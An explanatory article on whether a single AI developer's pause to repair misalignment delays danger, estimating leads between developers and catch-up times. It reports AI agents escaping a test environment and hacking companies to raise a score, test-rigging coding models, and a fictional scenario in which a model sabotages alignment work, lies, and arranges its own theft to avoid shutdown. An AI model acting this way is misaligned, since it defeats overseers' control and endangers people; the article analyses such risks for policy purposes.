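# Whether frontier AI capability keeps growing while one developer pauses to fix misalignment

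## What clock does the repair race against?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known, and Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms compete with them. All of them build models in roughly two stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a neural network learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In the later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good results, which turns a text predictor into an agent that can write software or run an experiment. The developer can't directly specify the model's aims at either stage. They emerge from training, and sometimes they aren't the ones the developer wanted.

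A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer did not intend and would reject. Many known cases are small, such as a coding model that rigs a test instead of fixing the program. In a larger case, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to raise the agents' score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A warning shot is an incident that reveals serious misalignment before it causes a catastrophe.

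A developer that finds its model misaligned can pause to repair it. How much that helps anyone outside the company depends on what other developers do in the meantime.

The global frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached, released or not. The danger level is the capability at which people could no longer reliably contain a misaligned model. Repair time is the time from detecting misalignment to having both a corrected model and evidence that the correction works. The developer (or country) at the frontier is the leader, and one behind it is a follower. The leader's lead is how long ago it reached the follower's current capability. Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to match the leader once the leader has halted. Some of a follower's progress is diffusion, meaning that it comes from the leader's published, copied, leaked or stolen work, including open-weight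 models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Catch-up time can exceed the lead because a halted leader produces less to copy.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops some or all of its capability work while others continue. In a coordinated pause, several developers stop together, by agreement or by law. A conditional pause commitment is a published promise to stop if a stated condition is met. Some of these promises lapse if rivals continue.

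Nobody knows exactly where the danger level lies, so nobody can measure how many months a developer is from reaching it. Researchers measure capability instead. One common measure is the time horizon, the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* puts the horizon's doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, a three-month lead corresponds to tasks about 1.7 times as long.

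### The argument

The case against relying on one developer's pause has four premises.

1. A pause stops the pausing developer's own approach to the danger level, and nobody else's.
2. The other developers keep moving towards that level at about the pace they would have kept anyway.
3. When the next of them arrives, its model will have the same flaw, or one as bad, and nobody will have repaired it.
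4. A misaligned model beyond the danger level endangers everyone, whoever built it.

The world's deadline is therefore the day the first developer anywhere reaches the danger level with an unrepaired model. If the leader pauses, it can delay that day only until the next developer reaches that level, however long the pause lasts. The repair has to be finished before then, and the leader does not control how soon the next developer arrives.

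People inside the industry accept much of this. Anthropic writes that a lab could pause alone immediately, but that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), a legal analysis, concludes that a single lab's pause would accomplish little. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios reports that the signatories acknowledge that competitive pressure keeps any one lab from slowing down on its own.

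That last point is about motives, and Axios describes it as a prisoner's dilemma: everyone might be safer if all slowed together, but whoever slows alone risks losing money, position and strategic influence. The time available for the repair doesn't depend on the leader's motives, though. Even if the leader's directors cared nothing for revenue and wanted only to lower the chance of catastrophe, like the imaginary developer "Magma" in Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, the follower would still catch up on the same day.

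*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes three dangers of a race between the United States and China: a rival may overtake the leader, war may break out, or humanity may lose control of AI. A leader that pauses raises its own chance of being overtaken. It hopes the repair will reduce the risk of losing control, which depends little on the developer's nationality. Rendall and colleagues also expect racing to weaken safety practices, making the next developer's AI more likely to have a flaw of its own. But they do not think China is yet committed to racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the assumption that every follower is racing toward the danger level is too strong.

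### Three invented developers

In this invented example, developer A is 6 months from the danger level, B is 9 months away and C is 12. All three advance at a steady pace, and their models all have the same flaw. A discovers the flaw today and halts for an 8-month repair.

The halt delays the first crossing from month 6, when A's model would have crossed, to month 9, when B's model does. A has stood still for 8 months, but the crossing comes only 3 months later, a delay equal to A's lead over B.

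| What happens | First crossing with an unrepaired model | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| A does not pause | Month 6 (A) | None |
| A pauses for 2 months, then resumes with the flaw still there | Month 8 (A) | 2 months |
| A pauses for 8 months and completes the repair | Month 9 (B) | 3 months |
| A needs 10 months for the repair | Month 9 (B), a month before the repair is ready | 3 months |
| A finishes in 8 months and B adopts the repair in time | Month 12 (C) | 6 months |
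| A finishes in 8 months and both B and C adopt the repair in time | None among the three | No deadline left |

Let R be the length of A's pause and L its lead over the next developer, B. If A resumes with the flaw in place, the delay is the smaller of R and L. If the repair works, A's own arrival no longer counts and the delay is L. Making the pause longer than L gives A more time to work, but it doesn't extend the delay unless something also happens at B.

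A three-month delay may still be worthwhile. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, though it grants that the trade-offs can make particular measures a bad idea. In the example, the 8-month repair finishes in time only because of the delay. Without it, A's flawed model would have crossed the danger level two months before the repair was done.

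A also falls behind. B reaches A's old position at month 3, so when A restarts at month 8, B is 5 months ahead. A is still 6 months from the danger level, but B is 1 month from it, which leaves A one month to do something about B.

A did not have to stop at once. Suppose it could do repair work just as fast while still advancing, and stopped advancing at month 5, one month short of the danger level. The repair would still be ready at month 8, just as A was losing its place to B, and the deadline would still be month 9. But A would spend those five months increasing the capability of a model it knows is misaligned. It would also have to judge correctly where the danger level is, and an error of one month would undo the plan.

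*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft research notes on what a responsible leading company should do, still recommends a version of this. The leader saves most of its lead until its models can automate both AI research and safety research, then pauses by default, on the reasoning that AI labour then gets more safety work out of each remaining month. The plan depends on human control methods working until then. If they don't, the roadmap allows for an earlier stop.

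### What a pause can stop

The first premise is that a pause stops the developer itself from moving closer to the danger level. That is true only of some pauses, because companies use the word "pause" for quite different measures.

| What the developer stops | What can continue | Effect on its approach to the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| Release to customers | Training, research, use inside the company | None directly; computers freed from serving customers may even speed it up |
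| Internal use of the model | Training, and research by people and older models | Slows research to the extent that the model was doing the work |
| RL training | Pre-training of larger models, research into methods | Existing models gain few new skills; the next generation still takes shape |
| Pre-training | RL training of existing models | Delays the next generation; present models keep improving |
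| All capability research | Safety work, data-centre construction | Stops it, though new hardware may let the developer move faster afterwards |

Halting release is the mildest measure on the list, and the easiest to mistake for a real stop because outsiders can see it. Stopping internal use slows a lab down more than it once did. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, so a lab in that position would slow its own engineers by switching off its best model. Axios reported that OpenAI paused model training after the July 2026 breach, which is a stronger measure than holding back a product but weaker than ending capability research. In the example with A, B and C, A stops everything, and a milder pause would gain less than three months.

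A paused model can still do harm, and so can a rival's model, but the follower's clock concerns only the rival's. The July breach arose from an evaluation, so a freeze on releases would not have prevented it. To prevent that kind of harm, the developer must shut the model down or tightly confine it. It has almost complete power to do this as long as no copy has escaped, regardless of its lead. If B were exactly level with A, a pause by A would add no time to the world's deadline, but A would still have good reason to switch off a model that was breaking into other companies.

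### What a finished repair is worth to everyone else

In month 8, A's repair is complete and B is one month from the danger level. The repair protects A's customers and staff from A's model. It protects people from B's model only if at least one other condition holds, and any such condition could also make the pessimistic conclusion wrong.

B might adopt the repair, but adopting it is harder than publishing it. B has to trust it, retrain with it and collect its own evidence that it works on a different and by now stronger model. The repair's effect on performance matters as much as its quality. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that competitors will use a solution the leader shares if it takes little away from performance, but that competitors who are racing hard will reject one that greatly reduces it. Two repairs that work equally well at A could therefore differ greatly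 in their value to the world.

B's model might lack the flaw. If the flaw came from something peculiar to A's training, then A was the only source of danger, and its pause removes the danger instead of postponing it by three months. Stopping alone does the most good in this case, but the case is less likely the more similar the developers' methods are. Whoever overtakes A might also solve the problem with its own, more capable models. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant disputes the claim that Anthropic has to stay in front by arguing that if alignment takes only a smart enough AI, the new leader will have one too. The same participant very much doubts that a smart enough AI is sufficient.

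B might also slow down. The table above treats B's pace as fixed, but a commenter on *How to think about slowing AI* objects to that assumption, arguing that drastic unilateral action creates new political possibilities. The commenter's example is Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, whose public warnings about it directly slowed hardly any research but changed what researchers and governments took seriously. In the discussion of an Anthropic pause, another participant thinks such a move is very unlikely to lead to a global pause, and adds that a company can make it only once. Both are judgements without data. If A's halt shocks B into stopping for five months, B arrives at month 14, but C still arrives at month 12 and sets the deadline, so moving the deadline any later would require C to slow down too.

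B may slow down without deciding to. An article in Lawfare points out that when the leader speeds up, its competitors often catch up faster. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. To the extent that A's advances were helping B move faster, A's pause slows B down, and the true gain is more than three months.

Last, A's repaired model might help defend against B's, for example by finding network vulnerabilities that B's model could exploit or by detecting its deceptions. But A has just paused its capability work for eight months, so its model would be the weaker one unless A can make up the difference with more computing power or help from a government.

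The AI2040 roadmap lists four ways in which a careful project might prevent misaligned superintelligence elsewhere: share the solution, outrace all competitors, have regulators stop them, or sabotage them. A developer that has already lost its lead cannot outrace the others. The roadmap also considers "self immolation", in which a leader pauses, deliberately lets itself be overtaken, puts everything into safety work, and passes the results to the new leader. Nobody could doubt the company's sincerity, but the new leader might botch or ignore the methods, and chief executives would almost certainly refuse such a plan.

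### The branch point in *AI 2027*

The best-known picture of a leader facing this choice is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It aims for predictive accuracy and is not meant as advice.

By September 2027 in the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has a model, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human and handles the company's own cybersecurity. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the undisturbed model had been sabotaging them. Probes of its internal activity suggest that much of its processing concerns deception and AI takeover. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to its predecessor while investigating.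 But all the evidence is circumstantial, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is "just two months behind".

The story splits into two endings here. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues, and the US government deploys the AI throughout the military and its own offices. Once the AI has enough robots that it no longer needs people, it kills them with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

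Up to a point, the slowdown resembles the example with A, B and C. The committee first cuts only the channel through which the copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Agent-4 is shut down later, after the team catches the copies in contradictory lies. OpenBrain then trains a more transparent replacement, Safer-1, which speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. In the example, A resumed from where it had stopped, but OpenBrain has to continue with a less capable model. DeepCent draws level by December, so OpenBrain's lead is gone about a month before the first aligned model, Safer-2, arrives in January 2028.

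Government intervention puts OpenBrain back in the lead by February. In November the US President uses emergency industrial powers to close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. Meanwhile, American cyberattacks slow Chinese progress by 40%.

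DeepCent never makes a repair that works. Its people suspect that their model has the same fault as Agent-4, but they cannot slow down without falling further behind, so the Chinese leadership settles for a method that promises alignment with little loss of performance. When American diplomats later warn that the resulting model is probably misaligned, their counterparts suspect a trick. Even the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* therefore includes a misaligned superintelligence. Humanity survives because the repaired American system is stronger and can strike a bargain with it. The story meets one condition for a repair to protect everyone, since the two models do share a flaw, but not another, since DeepCent does not adopt the repair. The outcome therefore depends on defence, which in turn depends on seizing the competitors' computers. *AI 2027* favours slowing down over racing, but does not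 endorse many of the steps that follow the slowdown.

In a later variant, the order to stop comes too late to contain the model. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 foresees its own shutdown and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The President orders every running instance at OpenBrain shut down, but by then the copy has strengthened DeepCent's model, and more copies escape from DeepCent's servers to data centres around the world. The United States falls behind China within weeks, partly because of the stolen copy.

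The scenario is not evidence about how long a real leader would have. Its two-month lead is an assumption, and in the variant two American competitors trail OpenBrain by one month, while DeepCent trails it by more than six. Planners who write about the same dilemma assume leads of a similar order. The AI2040 roadmap assumes 1 to 12 months. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies partly by the time available for safety work. It gives a leading company 2 to 9 months if it acts on its own, 1 to 3 years if the US government secures the time, and about 10 years if there is strong international cooperation.

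## How far behind is the next developer?

Planners assume the leading developer is anywhere from one month to a year ahead. A six-month pause to fix misalignment would fit easily within a one-year lead but would far exceed a one-month lead. No developer publishes its lead, so outsiders estimate it by comparing the benchmark scores of released models, and their estimates depend a good deal on the method they use.

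According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest ECI score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. By June 2026, 17 more models had held first place, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks. In September 2026, the two highest scores on the index were 167 and 165. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place that month with 53 on a separate index run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

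### Seven weeks at the top is not a seven-week lead

The 17 are models, not developers, and a developer's new model often replaces its own earlier one in first place. GPT-5 held first place for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro. By the index's dates and scores, an OpenAI model led for nearly all of the period from April 2025 to June 2026. The main interruption, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, lasted about three weeks. If a company released a slightly better model every month while all its rivals were a year behind, each model would hold first place for only a month, but the company's lead would be a year.

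The lead is also hard to measure because scores change only when a developer releases a model. On November 17, 2025, Google's main model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 146.2 points. OpenAI had passed that score in April with o3, so by this measure it led Google by seven months. The next day Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.4, three points above OpenAI's best. Google had been closing the gap for some time while it built the model, but outsiders couldn't see that progress. If OpenAI had decided on November 17 that it could pause for six months and stay ahead, it would have lost its lead the next day.

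Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160, giving Anthropic the lead for the first time since 2024. Another edition of the same index puts GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. The uncertainty intervals run from about 158 to 169 for Fable 5 and from 158 to 170 for GPT-5.5 Pro, so either model is about equally likely to be ahead. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and says that several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

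Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so each new result can also slightly change the scores of unchanged models. GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points in one edition and 161.3 in another. Some of the underlying results come from the developers, who may select flattering ones, though Epoch's own tests and independent leaderboards partly offset this.

### How late the followers arrive

A more direct method is to take a follower's model and look for the earliest model from another developer that scored as high, give or take one point. The scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in June 2026 give these delays:

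| Follower's model | Released | Score | Earliest match elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | June 9, 2026 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI), April 23, 2026 | 47 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | 155.1 | GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI), December 11, 2025 | 70 days |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | April 8, 2026 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), December 11, 2025 | 118 days |
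| Qwen3.7-Max (Alibaba) | May 19, 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 18, 2025 | 182 days |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | June 16, 2026 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), November 18, 2025 | 210 days |

These are the gaps on the day a follower releases its model, when they are smallest. Each gap then widens until the follower's next release, provided the leader keeps improving. The one-point allowance also makes the gaps look slightly smaller. Even so, they vary widely. Anthropic took less than seven weeks to match OpenAI's best model, while the two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Z.ai, took six to seven months to match Google's. American companies aren't always ahead of Chinese ones, though. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, from April 2026, scored 148.9, below both Chinese models in the table.

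The Chinese delays are consistent with an older Epoch AI comparison that covers a longer period. It compared the best Chinese and American models on each day since 2023 and found that the Chinese model trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months, and the maximum reflects how long Chinese developers took to produce a model better than GPT-4.

The Chinese gap and the open-weight gap are close but not equal. People often treat them as one number because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but Qwen3.7-Max, which is available only through Alibaba's own service, scores slightly higher than the open-weight GLM-5.2.

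For open-weight models alone, Epoch AI reports a lag of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it randomly redrew its benchmark data many times and recalculated the scores. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of those redraws. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score instead, the lag grew to six months.

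The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024. At that pace, 8 points take almost seven months, so the often-quoted lag of four months is the low end of what the same data support.

### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 has been tested more than most open-weight models, and its lag varies with the test. On the ECI, it arrived seven months after the closed model it matched. On the Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found a gap of only 3.4 months between GLM-5.2 and the equally capable GPT-5.4. The best closed model was still well ahead on that index, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

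Cyberattack skills are a narrower subject but bear more directly on danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, 4 to 7 months behind. The two ends of that range come from different kinds of test.

In the shorter test, each model had five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

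The longer test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a frontier model in cyber even when new. AISI gives these tests less weight because there are fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just can't keep track of a long task. A misaligned model that had to be contained would need both abilities, which is a reason to take the longer lag seriously.

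AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so the gap seemed to be shrinking. But in April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had ever seen. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps. The US government's testing body, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at writing working exploits.

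Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later, higher estimates. An October 2026 analysis puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity. In a September test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open-weight models trailed by about 7 months. The tests differ, so the rise from 4 months to 7 doesn't establish that the gap has widened. Interconnects' commentary *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes the model as matching the leading public American models, and asks whether the results are real.

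Developers can tune a model to do well on tests whose questions are public, and Epoch AI thinks that open-weight developers plausibly do more of this. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside firms hosting open models sometimes run them badly, which lowers their scores and makes the gap look larger. Applying the full correction to the four-month figure would give about eight months. Six or seven months seems a reasonable working estimate, though for a follower that has tuned its models to the tests, the gap is more likely to be longer than shorter.

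### What released models leave out

All of these are gaps between released models, but the danger level depends on the models developers have internally. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The lag between a developer's best internal model and its best released one also differs from company to company.

Suppose each developer waits a while between reaching a capability and releasing it. Then

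true lead = gap between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait.

If the releases are four months apart, and the leader waits three months to release a finished model while the follower waits one, the true lead is six months. If the leader waits one month and the follower three, the true lead is two months, even though the public scores are the same.

The public scores missed Mythos Preview. AISI's tests in April showed a large jump, but Epoch AI listed an early version of the model in June without a score. Anyone relying on the ECI in late April would have placed Anthropic about five points behind OpenAI, based on Claude Opus 4.7.

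A leader considering a pause knows its own unreleased model but has to guess at everyone else's. If it compares its internal model with its rivals' released ones, it overstates its lead by however long those rivals have held back their newer models. The rivals have little reason to correct the mistake. If the leader halts only its releases, rivals also appear to catch up. A model that a rival releases two weeks after a pause begins was mostly finished before the pause, which makes the releases of August to October 2026 harder to interpret.

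Benchmarks also become too easy to measure the gap accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores at or near the maximum on several hard benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Once the leader is near the maximum, further progress can barely raise its score, while the follower's score can still rise, so the gap appears to shrink. The ECI delays this problem by combining more than 50 benchmarks, but it still needs harder ones to be added as models improve.

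### From weeks of pause to growth in capability

How much a developer loses by pausing depends on how much capability others can add in that time. If the time horizon doubles every four months, after *t* months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/4). Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so the time horizon would grow by a factor of 2^0.35, or 1.27. The ECI grows linearly. At 15 points a year, a little above the 14 that Epoch AI measures, it would gain 15 × 42/365, or 1.7 points, in six weeks.

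| Length of pause | Horizon grows by a factor of | ECI points added |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| 6 weeks | 1.27 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 year | 8 | 15 |

During an 11-day pause, a ten-hour horizon would grow to 10 hours and 36 minutes. Neither measure could detect a change that small. GPT-5.5 Pro's score moved by almost 2 points between editions of the index, more than the frontier gains in six weeks, even though the model had not changed.

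Estimates of the doubling time differ. METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, put it at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole series since 2019 in its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*. Anthropic's figure of four months is between the two. The difference hardly matters for a short pause, since the time horizon grows by a factor of 1.39 in six weeks at the fast rate and 1.16 at the slow one. Over a year the factors are about 17 and 3.6, and a plan that works at one rate could easily fail at the other. Results from newer models can't yet show which rate is right, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and the best models have reached that length.

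The table's growth figures assume that some developer is still advancing the frontier. If the leader halts, a follower that is 2 points behind and gains 15 points a year needs about seven weeks to catch up, so the global frontier does not rise during the 11-day and six-week pauses. It rises by 5.5 points instead of 7.5 during a six-month pause, and by 13 instead of 15 during a year-long one. If the follower is 8 points behind, the frontier does not rise even during a six-month pause. These estimates assume that followers keep improving at the same rate after the leader halts, and that the scores of their released models also describe their internal models.

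### Which gap applies to which pause

If one company pauses alone, the relevant gap is between it and its nearest rival in any country, and in 2026 that rival has usually been American. On public scores, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 were 47 days apart in the spring, and there was a tie on one index in September. Some formal models assume a six-month lag, which is much closer to the gap with Chinese developers than to the gap with the nearest rival.

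If the US government stopped all American developers together, they would have until the nearest Chinese developer caught up. The record suggests that would take about six or seven months, with a low of four. That is several times longer than a single company could count on if it paused alone, and the extra time comes entirely from stopping its American rivals.

The open-weight gap measures how long it takes for a capability that only a few companies control to become available to people whom no pause agreement covers. AISI points out that nobody can recall a downloaded model, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Cost isn't much of a barrier either. A long run on the simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most people would still have to rent computers to run models of that size, but Epoch AI estimated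 in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year.

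## How long does a halted leader stay ahead?

A halted leader can stay ahead for longer than its lead time, because its followers have less and less left to copy. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates how much longer. Most of the paper is about agreements between two countries, but it starts with a leader that halts alone, a case that needs only one equation.

### The catch-up formula

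In Gan's model the follower does its own research and also picks up what the leader already knows. Each month,

follower's progress = *a* + *d* × *G*

where *a* is what the follower's own research adds, *G* is the gap in capability, and *d* is the share of the gap that copying closes in a month. Copying here stands for every form of diffusion.

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* a month. The follower's own research removes the same amount every month, while copying removes a fixed share of whatever is left. If the gap was *G*₀ at the halt, then after *t* months it is

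*G* = (*G*₀ + *a*/*d*) × e^(−*dt*) − *a*/*d*

The follower draws level when this reaches zero. Let *u* stand for *dG*₀/*a*, the ratio of copying to own research on the day of the halt. The catch-up time is then

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *d*

To compare *T* with the lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the halt, so the lead was neither growing nor shrinking. The follower was moving at *a* + *dG*₀, which makes the lead *G*₀/(*a* + *dG*₀) months. Dividing one by the other gives

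*T* / lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If the follower copies nothing, this ratio is 1 and the leader stays ahead for exactly as long as its lead. The ratio rises without limit as the follower copies more of its progress. A follower that copies most of its progress keeps pace only because it has a lot to copy. As it catches up with a leader that has stopped, it runs out of things to copy and has to close the remaining gap through its own, slower research.

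### Six months and seven weeks

Gan's main example has a lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12. The ratio is therefore 2, which requires a *u* of about 3.9 and a *d* of about 0.13 a month. Copying then supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. The formula gives this path, with the gap measured in months of progress at the earlier pace:

| Months since the halt | Gap remaining | Follower's pace, compared with before |
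|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

The leading American companies are much closer together, about seven weeks apart by public scores in the spring of 2026 and zero to two months apart by an AI Futures Project estimate. A rival that close probably does most of its own research. If *u* is given an invented value of 0.2, copying supplies a sixth of the rival's progress, and the rival takes about 7.7 weeks to close a seven-week lead. The fading of diffusion therefore keeps the leader ahead for less than five extra days.

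| Share of follower's progress from copying | Catch-up time with a 7-week lead | Catch-up time with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 weeks | 6 months |
| 17% (*u* = 0.2) | 7.7 weeks | 6.6 months |
| 50% (*u* = 1) | 9.7 weeks | 8.3 months |
| 80% (*u* = 3.9) | 14 weeks | 12 months |
| 94% (*u* = 15.8) | 21 weeks | 18 months |

### Where the 12 months come from

Gan's model takes the 12 months as an input. Both the lead and the catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's August 2026 post, *How to pace the US frontier*. It puts the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. The reason it gives is that much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using algorithms that Americans discovered. The post shows no calculation behind these judgments. Gan works backwards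 from them to the share of copying that would make both true.

That share depends heavily on the lead. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lead implies that copying accounts for 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58%. If copying instead accounts for 80%, a four-month lead lasts eight months after a halt and an eight-month lead lasts 16.

The one-year estimate also assumes that every American developer halts. If only one halts, Chinese developers can keep copying the others, so the halted company can't count on staying ahead for a year.

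### A follower with its own computing power

The formula assumes the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Gan also simulates a follower whose research speeds up as it gains computing power and better models help with the work. Total computing power doubles every six months in the simulation, whether or not anyone pauses. When Gan fits this version to the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up, copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6% of the gap a month, similar to the formula's result.

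A follower that relies more on itself gives a very different result, even if it starts equally far behind. Each follower below is six months behind when the leader halts:

| Share of progress from copying | Own research capacity, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
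| None | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row has as much computing power as the leader and catches up in less than its six-month lag, because the leader did those six months of work with less computing power than the follower has now. Such a follower was already gaining on the leader before the halt.

A developer that pauses therefore can't safely assume it will stay ahead for as long as its original lead. By the same formula, a rival with equal computing power that copies nothing would close a seven-week lead in about 6.4 weeks. Together with the 7.7 weeks above, this suggests that a pausing American company has six to eight weeks before its nearest American rival catches up, if the lead is seven weeks. The uncertainty about the lead is larger than the whole adjustment for copying.

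### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can slow down without stopping completely. If it keeps advancing at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/*d*, where *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. When *v* is less than *a*, this value is negative, so the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader finishes first. A leader whose speed is at least *a* stays ahead, because copying alone can't take the follower past it.

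In the six-month example, the threshold is about 20% of the leader's former pace. With the near-equal rival (*u* = 0.2), the threshold is 83%, so the leader can slow by only a sixth before it starts to lose its place.

In Gan's simulation, the threshold for staying ahead is 13.1% of the leader's full-speed pace, measured at the same date and capability. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computers used for research only doubles the speed of research, so the leader can hold that pace by using about 0.86% of its computing power for capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it uses 0.5%, it loses its lead after about 20 months.

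Even if a leader stays above the threshold, slowing down reduces how long it could later stop completely and remain ahead. In the six-month example, it could initially stop for 12 months. If it permanently slows to half its pace, that time shrinks towards 6.8 months, and at a quarter of its pace it shrinks towards 1.6. A company might call the slowdown safe because nobody has overtaken it, and then discover misalignment when it can stop for only seven weeks before losing its lead.

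A leader overtaken by a copier may regain the lead, because once the follower is in front it has nobody to copy and its own research is slow. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower passes it, but the leader is still the first to reach an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, less than four months after restarting. It can move that fast because its computing power kept growing during the pause. A company whose rival does its own research at nearly the same speed can't count on recovering this way.

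### What followers take from the leader

Whether a leader gains five days or six months depends on *u*, which nobody has measured. Researchers do have evidence about the separate channels through which capability spreads.

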